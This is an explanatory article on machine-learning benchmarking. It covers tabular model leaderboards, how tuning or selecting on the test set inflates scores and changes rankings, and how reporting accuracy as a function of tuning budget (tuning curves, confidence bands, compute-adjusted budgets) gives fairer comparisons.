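Ensembling still helps RealMLP most and CatBoost least, but with tuning alone, RealMLP is now practically tied with CatBoost instead of trailing it. RealMLP's recorded search time has fallen by more than half since 2025, so the maintainers have probably rerun it with different hardware or software.

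The ranking also depends on the size of the table. Across classification and regression, tuned RealMLP leads tuned CatBoost by 45 points on data sets with up to 10,000 training rows and trails it by 64 on larger ones. After ensembling, RealMLP leads by 106 points on the small data sets and by 8, effectively a tie, on the larger ones.

### Pretrained models take the lead

TabPFN-3.5 is 384 points ahead of ensembled RealMLP in the classification ranking, a gap that implies winning about nine in ten comparisons. It needs no hyperparameter search, and it accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns, so it avoids the size limits that excluded TabPFNv2 from a third of TabArena. It predicts 1,000 rows in about half a second, which is much faster than ensembled RealMLP but around twelve times slower than tuned CatBoost.

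Newer models have already overtaken it on classification. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports the official leaderboard of 16 November, which has 109 entries from 59 models. LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular lead on classification, followed by the company's own model, Seldon. All three are pretrained, and the top twelve entries overall are default configurations. Tuning and ensembling therefore no longer decide which model ranks first, though they still affect the order of trees and ordinary networks.

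A default configuration can still be an ensemble. Seldon's classifier averages eight predictions, each from a differently transformed version of the table, and TabPFN-3.5 also averages eight. The smaller TabPFN-3.5-Fast normally averages four, and its overall rating falls from 1780 to 1703 with a single prediction. If the leaderboard allowed each pretrained model only one prediction, some of the closely rated models at the top could change places.

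The choice of benchmark also affects the order of the top models. Seldon beats Kumo-Tabular in 35% to 38% of comparisons on TabArena and on the randomly split part of BeyondArena, a newer benchmark from the same maintainers. On TabBench, which Neuralk-AI built and runs itself, Seldon wins 54%. TabBench uses different data sets and scores everything by ROC AUC, which could explain the reversal without anyone having tuned the benchmark to suit Seldon, but the independent results deserve more weight.

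Muon, one of the optimisers that did well on AlgoPerf when tuned for each task, has also been used to train tabular models. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used it instead of AdamW to pretrain a model that beats its predecessor, TabICLv2, by 115 points on TabArena. They attribute the improvement mainly to better artificial tables, which alone added 228 points on regression, so Muon's own contribution is largely unclear. The search spaces for RealMLP and TabM on the first leaderboard don't include the choice of optimiser. If Muon suits tabular networks, switching to it could improve their results relative to trees without any change in architecture.

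Trees and ordinary networks remain competitive on harder kinds of data. TabArena now also ranks models on BeyondArena, whose 142 data sets include predictions for later dates and for new groups, such as patients from a different hospital. TabPFN-3.5 came first overall when Jäger and colleagues tested it there in September, but tuned and ensembled MLPs still did best on later dates, new groups and tables with more than 100,000 rows. Many of the data sets that test predictions for later dates are also very large. When the researchers left out the largest tables, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of the older models on later dates and new groups, so size may explain much of the MLPs' advantage.

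## When selecting on the test set changes a ranking

TabArena chooses each configuration by cross-validation on the training rows and uses the test rows only for the final score. Many other comparisons select on the test set, sometimes by accident and sometimes because the benchmark has no separate validation set. A model picked for its test score usually looks better than it is. Whether this changes a ranking depends on how the competing models were picked.

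Suppose that selecting on the test set inflates model 1's score by b1 points and model 2's by b2. Leaving other noise aside,

reported lead of model 1 = real lead + b1 − b2

If researchers select only model 1 on the test set, b2 is zero and the reported lead includes all of b1. If they select both models on the test set, most of the inflation may cancel. A 2026 study with unequal selection rules and another study with equal ones reached very different results.

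### Orcetra and its 57% win rate

AutoML software automatically searches for a good model and hyperparameters for a given table of data. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, audited Orcetra, a small AutoML system they had written. It fits a fixed pool of standard models, then runs a random search that favours whichever kind of model has done best so far. They had compared it with two established systems, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 382 classification and 131 regression data sets, with a nominal 60 seconds per data set.

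Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the 513 data sets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, and the rest were ties. If Orcetra and FLAML were equally good, the chance of such a lopsided result between them would be about 1 in 10^45. That calculation rules out luck, but not the effect of two systematic faults in the comparison.

Orcetra trained every candidate on 80% of the rows, scored each one on the test set, which was the other 20%, and reported the highest score. FLAML and AutoGluon used only the training rows to choose their models and used the test set once.

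Orcetra also checked the clock only before starting a new candidate, so a slow model could run far past the deadline. It took a median of 120 seconds per data set, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. Zhang and Zhao ran four data sets at a time on one machine, which led FLAML and AutoGluon to try fewer configurations, while Orcetra took longer.

In a later rerun of the regression tasks, Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91 out of 131, although its own scores were identical on 117 of the tasks. The machine was busier during the rerun, which lowered its rivals' scores.

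Zhang and Zhao then corrected both faults and repeated the comparison on a random sample of 143 data sets. Orcetra now chose its model on a validation set, retrained it on all the training rows and used the test set once. A separate process enforced the deadline, and each system had five processor cores to itself. These are the percentages of data sets that each system won:

| | Original rules | Corrected rules |
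|---|---|---|
| Orcetra | 59.4 | 34.3 |
| AutoGluon | 19.6 | 27.3 |
| FLAML | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| Tie | 9.8 | 10.5 |

Orcetra still won most often, but head to head it beat FLAML by only 73 data sets to 62 and AutoGluon by 68 to 62, which could easily be chance. Orcetra had been the clear winner before the correction, but afterward the three were effectively tied. Even the corrected results may slightly favor Orcetra, because a missing software package prevented AutoGluon from using one of its neural networks.

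### Separating selection from computing time

During the corrected run, Zhang and Zhao scored each candidate on both the validation set and the test set, so they could compare the two selection rules using the same trained models. On the 104 data sets with both scores, Orcetra won 37.5% when they selected on the test set and 32.7% when they selected on the validation set. Selecting on the test set therefore accounts for 4.8 percentage points of the 25-point fall, or about a fifth. Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the rest to unequal computing time.

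The 4.8-point difference amounts to five data sets: 39 wins compared with 34. Its direction isn't in doubt, because the highest test score can't be lower than the test score of the candidate that validation picks, but its size is much less certain.

The two faults also reinforced each other. Extra time let Orcetra try more candidates, and trying more candidates tends to raise the best test score by chance. The corrected searches tried a median of only 16 candidates, so selecting on the test set may have raised Orcetra's score more in the original run.

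One result doesn't fit the explanation well. In an earlier comparison with a 30-second limit, Zhang and Zhao ran one data set at a time. The median times were almost equal (30.0 seconds for Orcetra and 31.3 for FLAML), but Orcetra beat FLAML on 78.4% of the data sets. Unequal time can't explain most of that margin, and a selection effect of about five points would explain only a small part. They didn't repeat this comparison under corrected rules, so the cause remains unclear.

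Retraining the chosen model on all the training rows raised Orcetra's win rate on the 104 data sets from 32.7% to 40.4%. This gain was larger than the one from selecting on the test set, and it is legitimate because retraining only adds back the training examples held out for validation.

### An upper bound on the inflation

Before the corrected run, Zhang and Zhao had estimated the inflation from the number of candidates, K, and the number of test rows, m. Suppose all K candidates have the same true accuracy p. Each one's test score then varies around p with a standard deviation of

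σ = √(p × (1 − p) / m)

For an accuracy of 74.9% and 6,000 test rows, which are typical of their classification tasks, σ is 0.56 percentage points.

The chance that a normally distributed score lies more than t standard deviations above its mean is at most e^(−t²/2). Among K scores, the expected number that far out is therefore at most K × e^(−t²/2), which falls to one when t = √(2 ln K). The best of K scores rarely lies much further out than this, and on average it exceeds p by at most

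σ × √(2 ln K)

With 40 candidates, √(2 ln K) is 2.72, so the bound is about 1.5 points. Averaging the bounds calculated for each data set gives 1.30 points. The number of candidates has little effect, since going from 20 to 60 raises the factor only from 2.45 to 2.86. Test set size matters more, because quadrupling the rows halves σ.

On the classification tasks, Orcetra's median lead over its better rival was 0.10 points, far below the bound. The gap was smaller than the data set's bound on 78% of these tasks, so a calculation from two numbers would have shown that most of the individual wins were too narrow to trust.

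### Why the measured inflation was five times smaller

Using the records of the corrected run, Zhang and Zhao compared the highest test score among the first n candidates in each search with the test score of the one they would have picked on the validation set. The average difference was 0.11 points for two candidates, 0.13 for ten and 0.27 for eighty. The largest of these averages is only about a fifth of the bound.

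They attribute this mainly to testing all candidates on the same rows. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 rows have wrong labels, and every candidate is marked wrong on them. Every score falls by one percentage point, but the order stays the same, so picking the highest score gains nothing from these errors. It can gain only from rows on which the candidates differ.

For two equally accurate models, let d be the share of rows that one of them gets right and the other gets wrong. The difference between their test scores then has a standard deviation of

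√(d / m)

If two models with 75% accuracy made independent errors, d would be 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%, and the standard deviation of the difference between their scores would be 0.79 points on 6,000 rows. If they differed on only 5% of rows, it would be 0.29 points. Each model's score is equally uncertain in both cases, but in the second case the models share most of that uncertainty, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

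Real classifiers share many of their errors. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, both classifiers in a pair were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%. All 66 were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%. The researchers also ran a random hyperparameter search for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and again found much more agreement than chance would produce.

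Shared rows probably don't fully explain the factor of five. By the formula, 85% agreement reduces the noise in a comparison to about 63% of its value under independent errors, whereas a factor of five would require a reduction to 20%. Candidates from a single search may agree more often, but Zhang and Zhao don't report how often Orcetra's did.

The bound is also loose for other reasons. It assumes 40 candidates, which gives 2.72 standard deviations, but a typical corrected search tried 16, for which the exact expected maximum is 1.77. Zhang and Zhao add that the bound compares the luckiest candidate with an average one, whereas the measurement compares it with the candidate that validation picked, which is already a good one. On two thirds of the classification data sets, selecting on the test set led to the same test score as selecting on validation. On one of the others, it raised the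 score by 3.25 points.

The inflation can be much larger on small data sets. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured it on 2,047 two-class tables with a median of about 1,900 rows. Choosing among several configurations by their test scores raised ROC AUC by 0.040 on average, and picking the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. The gain from picking seeds vanished by 5,000 rows, but some of the gain from picking configurations remained at 100,000. Roth attributes this remainder to real differences between the models, and estimates that about 90% of the configuration gain is noise at typical data set sizes.

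### What happens when every model is tuned on the test set

Researchers often tune image and text classifiers on the test set. The official test labels for ImageNet and for GLUE, a collection of language tasks, aren't public, so researchers usually both tune and report on the validation data, as Wightman and colleagues did with A2 on ImageNet. Fregonara and colleagues therefore asked whether such results still rank models correctly if everyone does this.

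They used five benchmarks with eight architectures each. MNIST-1D consists of short artificial signals based on handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 of small photographs. The other three are GLUE tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). For each architecture, they repeated this procedure 30 times:

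1. Draw a new training set at random, and divide the unused examples equally into a validation set and a test set.
2. Draw 30 random configurations, each with its own random seed.
3. Train each configuration once and score it on both the validation set and the test set.
4. Note which configuration did best on each set, and compare the test scores of the two.

This adds up to 36,000 trained models. Both rules choose from the same 30 models, so a lucky split or an unusually good batch of configurations can't favour one rule over the other. The rules differ only in which set of examples they use to choose. The inflation is zero when the same configuration does best on both sets, as happened in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs.

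Fregonara and colleagues then ranked the architectures by their average scores over the 30 runs. To test unequal rules, they tuned one model on the test set and the other seven on validation data, and repeated this for each model. To test equal rules, they tuned all eight on the test set. The last two columns show how many of the eight models overtook another model.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Inflation (points) | Unequal rules | Equal rules |
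|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.7–1.6 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1–0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.3–2.8 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.0–1.6 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.2–0.9 | 4 | 1 |

Under unequal rules, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival, and a model could take first place this way on three benchmarks. Only two models overtook a rival under equal rules, and the winner did not change on any benchmark.

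When the MNIST-1D networks were tuned on validation data, MLP-Giant came first with 64.59% and MLP-Larger third with 63.58%, a gap of 1.01 points. Tuning on the test set added 1.17 points to MLP-Larger, enough to put it first if the other networks had kept their validation tuning. But it also added 0.97 points to MLP-Giant, so when both were tuned on the test set, MLP-Larger narrowed the gap by only 0.20 points and stayed third.

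As with training recipes, selecting on the test set changes the order of two models only if the trailing model gains more than the leader and the difference exceeds the gap between them. When only the trailing model is selected on the test set, the leader gains nothing, so the trailing model's whole gain counts toward closing the gap. If every model gained the same amount, the ranking would stay the same.

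The real gains weren't exactly equal. On RTE, the weakest model, DistilBERT, gained 2.81 points and the strongest, RoBERTa, gained 1.26. But DistilBERT had been 14.6 points behind, so its larger gain didn't change their order. The two models that did overtake a rival had been only 0.30 points behind on MRPC and 0.14 on CoLA. Chance would typically produce gaps of about 0.35 and 0.23 between two such averages, so neither original order was reliable.

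Averages over 30 runs hide some reordering, and most published rankings use a single split of the data. Within a single run, tuning all eight models on the test set instead of the validation set reversed an average of 1.0 (CIFAR-10) to 3.6 (MRPC) of their 28 pairs. Repeating the whole procedure with new splits and seeds, without any test tuning, reversed 2.5 and 7.2 pairs respectively. Tuning every model on the test set therefore reorders close models, but less than repeating the experiment does.

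Fregonara and colleagues also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 photographs. Those chosen on validation data averaged 86.16% accuracy and those chosen on test data 86.12%, effectively the same. Choosing a configuration on the test set worked as well as choosing it on the validation set, but after that, the test set was no longer good for measuring that configuration's accuracy.

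### The limits of equal rules

The CIFAR-10 results add little to the evidence that rankings hold when the same selection rule applies to every model. Selecting on the test set inflated scores by at most 0.18 points, and most of the models were further apart than that. Even when the rules differed between models, only one of the eight moved ahead of another, so the order was almost certain to hold under the same rule.

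All the searches were also short and random. Thirty trials are few by the standards of a large laboratory, although inflation stayed small when the researchers gave MLP-Giant 100 trials and much larger data sets. In a random search, no configuration depends on earlier scores. People and more advanced search programs use earlier test scores to decide what to try next, which can exploit the test set much more.

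According to Mania and colleagues, the largest error in the measured accuracies of k models fixed in advance grows roughly as √(log k / n), where n is the number of test examples. A simple strategy that uses earlier test scores to build the next model can raise this error to about √(k / n), which is almost five times as large for 100 models. They also prove that similarity between models reduces the risk of large errors in both cases, so the worst case may be rare in practice.

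In this experiment, every architecture was tuned under the same rules and had exactly 30 trials. If one team tries three configurations on the test set and another tries 300, both have tuned on the test set, but by the formula for the best of n normal scores, the second team can expect to gain more than three times as much from luck. RSCNN's best of 300 votes on point clouds was an extreme case of this.

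The gain from picking checkpoints on the test set can also depend on the architecture. In one of Goyal and colleagues' point-cloud comparisons, PointNet++ overtook DGCNN because it gained more. DGCNN had led by only 0.2 points so, as in the GLUE results, only close models changed places.

Fregonara and colleagues don't recommend tuning on the test set, but they suggest that researchers who do it say so and compare their results only with others obtained the same way. This is reasonable for a ranking, as long as the number of trials is also public. The accuracy figures themselves are still too high.

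### Old rankings on new test sets

Researchers had been reusing the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade when *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced new test sets for both. The new sets followed the original procedures as closely as possible, down to the instructions for labellers. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set.

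If years of tuning on the old images had caused the fall, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, because their designers had more old results to learn from. The opposite happened. On ImageNet, the new scores closely followed a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Two models that scored 75% and 80% on the old images would be expected to score about 63.1% and 68.6% on the new ones, so the lead would grow from 5.0 to 5.6 points. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. The order hardly changed on either benchmark. AlexNet, for example, ranked 64th on both the old and the new ImageNet images. The first-place ImageNet model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but they had started only 0.4 points apart and both scored 72.2% on the new images.

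Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They made two more versions of the ImageNet set from photographs that the labellers had agreed on more often. Accuracy was about 12 points lower on the first version, the hardest, than on the original images, and about 2 points higher on the easiest. All the images in these sets had correct labels, so small differences in how people select photographs can change scores by more than most new architectures do.

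Reusing the test set may still have inflated the scores in this study. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, inflating every model's score by roughly the same amount would leave both the order and the slope unchanged, and they couldn't have separated this from the effect of harder images. Fregonara and colleagues later produced a similar pattern deliberately. The two studies complement each other. The first examines real research habits, but how much anyone tuned on the test images is unknown. The second controls the tuning but covers only short random searches.

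### Unequal rules on a drug-discovery leaderboard

A public leaderboard can't guarantee that all entrants follow the same rules if anyone can download the test answers. *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 leaderboards run by Therapeutics Data Commons. The tasks are to predict how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a potential drug, and whether it is toxic. Some are classification tasks and others require predicting a number.

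The researchers built one family of gradient boosting models and tuned it in two ways. When they chose the input features and hyperparameters by cross-validation on the training data, it reached the top three on 2 of the 22 leaderboards. When they used the test data for these choices, it reached the top three on 10 and came first on 5. In predicting whether a substance causes mutations, it rose from 10th to 1st as its ROC AUC increased from 0.842 to 0.872. In predicting liver damage, it rose from 16th to 2nd.

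These jumps are larger than most of those in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, probably for two reasons. The search added groups of features step by step according to their scores, then used a method that bases each new trial on earlier ones, so it could fit the test set more closely than random search can. Many entries on these leaderboards also have very similar scores, so a small gain can move an entry up many places.

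The audit also found accidental cases. One developer's code for two entries, GradientBoost and XGBoost, randomly re-split the full data before tuning, which put molecules from the official test set into the validation set. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected this, GradientBoost fell from 1st to 3rd on its leaderboard and XGBoost from 2nd to 8th on another.

Test-set tuning doesn't explain the whole ranking, however. MapLight, which uses the same input features for all 22 tasks, was in the top three on 17 of the leaderboards, more than the deliberately overfitted models were. When the researchers reran it, most of its scores changed by less than 0.01. Several of the researchers work for Receptor.AI, which develops competing models, but their main recommendation is that the organisers should keep the test data hidden and run the submitted models themselves, which would restrict the researchers'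 own entries too.

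## Reporting accuracy as a function of tuning budget

The rankings mostly held when Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, but the team had also given every architecture exactly 30 trials. Readers of most papers can't check whether the searches were equal. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, 74% gave at least some of the winning hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

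That survey comes from *Show Your Work*, in which Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues propose replacing the single best score with a tuning curve. The curve plots the expected best validation score against the number of hyperparameter trials, from one up to the number the researchers ran. Anyone who has finished a random search already has the data to draw it.

### Estimating the curve from one search

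The direct way to find the expected best of n trials would be to repeat an n-trial search many times and average the winners. Dodge and colleagues get an estimate from a single search of B trials:

1. Sort the scores from the lowest, x1, to the highest, xB.
2. Estimate the chance that a new trial scores at most xi as i/B, the share of observed scores that low.
3. The chance that n independent trials all score at most xi is then (i/B)ⁿ.
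4. The best of the n trials therefore equals xi with probability (i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ.
5. Multiply each score by its probability and add up the results.

The third step requires independent trials, which random search provides. Bajgar and colleagues derived the expected best result of n trials in the same way a year earlier.

Suppose five trials of a linear classifier score 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, and five trials of a neural network score 62, 70, 77, 82 and 86. For a budget of two trials, the probabilities are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the estimates are

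linear: (1×78 + 3×79 + 5×80 + 7×81 + 9×82) / 25 = 80.8

network: (1×62 + 3×70 + 5×77 + 7×82 + 9×86) / 25 = 80.2

For three trials, the numerators become 1, 7, 19, 37 and 61, over 125. The full curves are:

| Trials | Linear classifier | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 75.4 |
| 2 | 80.8 | 80.2 |
| 3 | 81.2 | 82.4 |
| 4 | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 81.6 | 84.2 |

The linear classifier is the better choice for one or two trials, and the network is better for three or more. The accuracy curves for models P and Q crossed in the same way, but that result assumed normally distributed scores, and this method doesn't need that assumption. Reporting only the best scores, 82 and 86, would hide the crossing.

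### Text classifiers that changed places

Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional network, classifying sentences from film reviews into five categories from very negative to very positive. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the convolutional network did for larger budgets. The best validation score was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. That gap is about eight of the 1,101 validation sentences, so it is weak evidence that the network would do better on new sentences, even after a long search.

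A second experiment compared accuracy by time spent instead of number of trials. The models labeled sentences as positive or negative and differed in how they turned words into numbers. GloVe gives a word the same numbers wherever it appears, while ELMo, a pretrained network, gives it numbers that depend on the rest of the sentence. GloVe was best for budgets under 2 hours. ELMo without further training was best between about 6 hours and a day, and ELMo with further training was better still after 10 days. An earlier study had recommended ELMo without further training, which was the best choice only in the middle range.

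Readers can also use the curves in reverse, to estimate how much tuning went into a published score. On SciTail, a data set about whether one sentence supports another, a simple word-overlap baseline needed about 2 trials to match its published accuracy in expectation. DGEM, the new model in the paper that introduced SciTail, needed about 20. BiDAF, a question-answering network, needed 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor. These estimates are rough because the original papers didn't give their search ranges, so Dodge and colleagues had to choose their own.

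### Bias at the end of the curve

In the worked example, the network's best score in five trials was 86, but its estimate for five trials is 84.2. The estimate is lower because the method treats the five scores as the whole distribution, so a hypothetical search can draw the same trial twice and miss another. A hypothetical search of five trials includes the top score with probability 1 − (4/5)⁵, or 67%.

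Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average for every budget above one trial, unless all the scores are equal. Their correction averages the best score over all sets of n different trials. With five trials there are ten possible pairs. The network's 86 is the best score in four of them, 82 in three, 77 in two and 70 in one:

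(4×86 + 3×82 + 2×77 + 1×70) / 10 = 81.4

The linear classifier gets 81.0, so the network now leads at two trials instead of three. The bias can also rank the wrong classifier first at the end of a curve. In simulations based on real classifiers of news articles, an LSTM was truly better than a multilayer perceptron for budgets of 20 to 25 trials, but with searches of 25 trials, the original estimate put the perceptron ahead on average.

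Dodge and colleagues replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that the corrected estimate varies more from one search to the next than the original does. They ran 100 trials each of a convolutional network and a linear text classifier, repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 of them, and checked which model each estimate ranked first. The corrected estimate ranked the wrong model first more often, so they still recommend the original.

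Their test used only the last point of each curve, where the corrected estimate is the highest score observed and so depends on one possibly lucky trial. The test is therefore a good argument against comparing single best scores, but is less informative about the rest of the curve. The two methods give nearly the same estimates when the budget is much smaller than the number of trials, so running more trials than the largest budget of interest avoids most of the difference between them.

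### Confidence bands

Neither estimate shows how much the curve would change if someone repeated the search. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials for each of the news-article classifiers. In the first sample, the LSTM overtook the perceptron after 13 trials by the corrected estimate and after 20 by the original, but in the second sample it never did.

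The usual way to measure uncertainty in a curve of accuracy against tuning budget is the bootstrap, which redraws the observed scores many times and recalculates the curve. It works badly here because redrawing can never produce a score above the best one seen. Tang and colleagues found that, with 50 trials and a budget of 20, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time.

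Lourie and colleagues put upper and lower limits on the probability that a single trial scores at most x, for every x at once. Raising both limits to the power n gives limits for the best of n trials. The resulting band contains the entire tuning curve with exactly the stated probability, for any continuous distribution of scores.

Lourie and colleagues also replace the mean with the median, the score that half of all searches would beat. After n trials, the median is the score that a single trial stays below with probability 0.5^(1/n). For ten trials that probability is 93.3%, so the height of the curve at ten trials depends on the top 7% of configurations. A search of 48 trials will contain only about three of these, which is why the confidence bands need so much data. To put a useful upper limit on the curve for the first k trials at 80% confidence, Lourie and colleagues needed about 6.25k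 trials, or 125 for a budget of 20.

Their main example compares DeBERTaV3, a pretrained language model, with its predecessor DeBERTa, using 48 trials each. The 80% bands don't overlap, and they conclude that there is strong evidence for DeBERTaV3 at all budgets. By their own rule, however, 48 trials give a useful upper limit only up to a budget of about eight, so the bands don't fully support the claim for larger budgets.

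### The shape of the search space near its best point

Saying more from the same number of trials requires an assumption about the scores. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, assume that the error near the best configuration looks like the bottom of a bowl, rising with the square of the distance. Configurations with an error within ε of the lowest then lie within a distance proportional to √ε. If γ hyperparameters matter, the share of the search space that they fill is proportional to

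ε^(γ/2)

Halving the remaining gap to the best error therefore takes about twice as many trials if γ is 2 and four times as many if γ is 4, ignoring seed noise. Lourie and colleagues call γ the effective number of hyperparameters. It can be much smaller than the number tuned, which fits Bergstra and Bengio's finding that only a few hyperparameters have much effect.

They tested the bowl shape on 1,024 random configurations for each of three tasks. With normally distributed seed noise added, it fitted the best 34% of configurations for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and the best 57% for DeBERTaV3. They also retrained eight of the ResNet-18 configurations 128 times each. All but the worst had about the same seed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points, close to the 0.10 that Wightman and colleagues measured for ResNet-50.

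With 48 trials, the older bands give no upper limit beyond a budget of 8, while the new ones extend past 48. But the new bands are only as reliable as the bowl assumption, and the researcher has to judge by eye where the bowl begins.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied these tools to language models of different sizes. The share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% for a model with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for one with 134 million. Random search therefore needs 37 trials for a 95% chance of finding such a configuration for the small model, and 10 for the large one. If classifiers behave the same way, a tuning curve from a small version of a network will make the full-size version look harder to tune than it is.

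Lourie and colleagues also compared two places to put the normalisation layers in a transformer, before each block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Pre-norm did better over the sizes tested. Extra tuning can't explain its lead, because post-norm had four times as many trials at the two smaller sizes. One way of extrapolating the results puts post-norm ahead at much larger sizes, but they warn that such extrapolations are unreliable.

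### Scoring methods by how easily they tune

A tuning curve depends on the search space as well as the model. In the worked example, suppose the network's developers knew from experience which learning rates to avoid, and narrowed the range so that the scores of 62 and 70 never occurred. The other three scores average 81.7, so the network would lead from the first trial with no change to its design. Dodge and colleagues accept that giving each model the same number of trials therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

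In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues propose treating the hyperparameter search distribution as part of the optimiser. An optimiser's designers would publish one distribution for all tasks, and benchmarks would report the expected best score at each tuning budget, so hard-to-tune optimisers would score worse at small budgets.

No such distributions existed for SGD or Adam, so the researchers ran a wide search, kept the configurations within 20% of the best result on each task and fitted a distribution to them. They then scored the optimisers on mostly the same tasks, so the curves probably look somewhat better than they would on new tasks.

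Sivaprasad and colleagues found that tuning only Adam's learning rate was the most reliable choice across nine tasks. On the classification tasks, it beat tuning all of Adam's settings on average for budgets of up to 16 trials. The SGD variants were about 20% behind it at small budgets and 10% behind at large ones, while tuning all of Adam's settings came within 2% to 3% of it. Choi and colleagues got better results from tuning all the settings, but they chose search ranges for each task, which Sivaprasad and colleagues regard as closer to an unlimited budget.

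They also suggest condensing each curve into one number, a weighted average with more weight on small budgets. In the worked example, weights of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 give the linear classifier 80.6 and the network 79.0. Equal weights give them 81.0 and 81.1, which puts the network first. A single number is convenient for a leaderboard, but whoever sets the weights chooses the budget for everyone else, which is the problem the curve was supposed to solve. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), another optimiser benchmark, avoids this by using several fixed budgets, starting with a single run.

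### Trials, time or money

In the film-review experiment, one trial took 39 seconds for the convolutional network and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression, so logistic regression could finish all 50 of its trials in the time the network took for two. When both classifiers get the same number of trials, the network overtakes logistic regression at about ten. With equal time, the network would need more than ten trials to move ahead, because it would have to beat the result of logistic regression's whole search.

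Seconds aren't comparable here either, because the network ran on a graphics processor and logistic regression on an ordinary processor. Rental cost would put both on one scale, and it would favour logistic regression even more because graphics processors usually cost more to rent. But prices differ between providers and change over time. If a paper reports the number of trials, the average time per trial and the hardware, readers can work out the cost.

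Lourie and colleagues recommend multiplying the number of trials by the average compute per trial, measured for example in arithmetic operations. This adjustment matters even for a single model if the search changes the training length. They compared tuning DeBERTaV3's number of epochs with leaving it at the default of three, and after adjusting for compute they found weak evidence that the default was better.

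Measuring the tuning budget in trials rather than time still has advantages. The estimators assume a fixed number of independent trials, but under a time limit the number depends on how long each trial takes. *Accuracy Can Lie* (2025), a study of tuning software systems rather than classifiers, notes that other programs running on the same machine can also distort time measurements. This happened in the Orcetra comparison. More than 60% of the tuning methods covered in the study measure their budgets in trials.

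Counting trials is misleading when choosing the next configuration takes a lot of time. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a language-model agent that tunes mathematical solvers, and the agent's budget includes the time the language model and its tools take between trials. AlgoPerf avoids most of these problems by measuring how long each competitor takes to reach a target on identical machines, but few research groups can rerun every competitor on their own hardware.

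### When the ranking settles later than the scores

The ranking of models may still be changing even when a flat tuning curve suggests that a model is well tuned. The largest test of this used control tasks, not classifiers. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) used recordings of earlier behaviour to train 162,864 policies, programs that choose actions for a simulated robot or a video-game player. They compared ten algorithms on 114 data sets and aimed for 200 trials of each algorithm on each data set, which took nearly a million hours of processor time.

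In continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the force on a joint, most of the improvement from hyperparameter search came within 25 to 50 trials, but it took more trials to reach the same ranking as the full search. This makes sense if the leading algorithms have similar scores, since small late gains can still reorder them. In discrete control, where the policy picks from a short list of actions, the ranking mostly matched the full search's after 10 to 25 trials, while the scores kept rising.

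Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. That seems reasonable for finding a good policy, but their own results suggest it is too few for ranking algorithms in continuous control. Even the slower convergence may look better than it is, because the reference ranking comes from the same 200 trials. Agreement with that ranking must therefore be perfect by trial 200, whether or not another 200 trials would give the same order.

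They also found that variation between configurations exceeded variation between seeds in 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and data set they examined. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two were about equal. Extra seeds are therefore a poor substitute for more trials early in a search, but become more useful once the remaining candidates are all good.

### Who uses tuning curves now

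Like Omi and colleagues, Fregonara and colleagues recently plotted results against tuning budget. They show how often tuning on the test set beats tuning on validation data at each budget up to 30 trials. TabArena reports default and tuned results, which are two points on a curve, and anyone could estimate the rest of the curve from its stored results for 200 random configurations.

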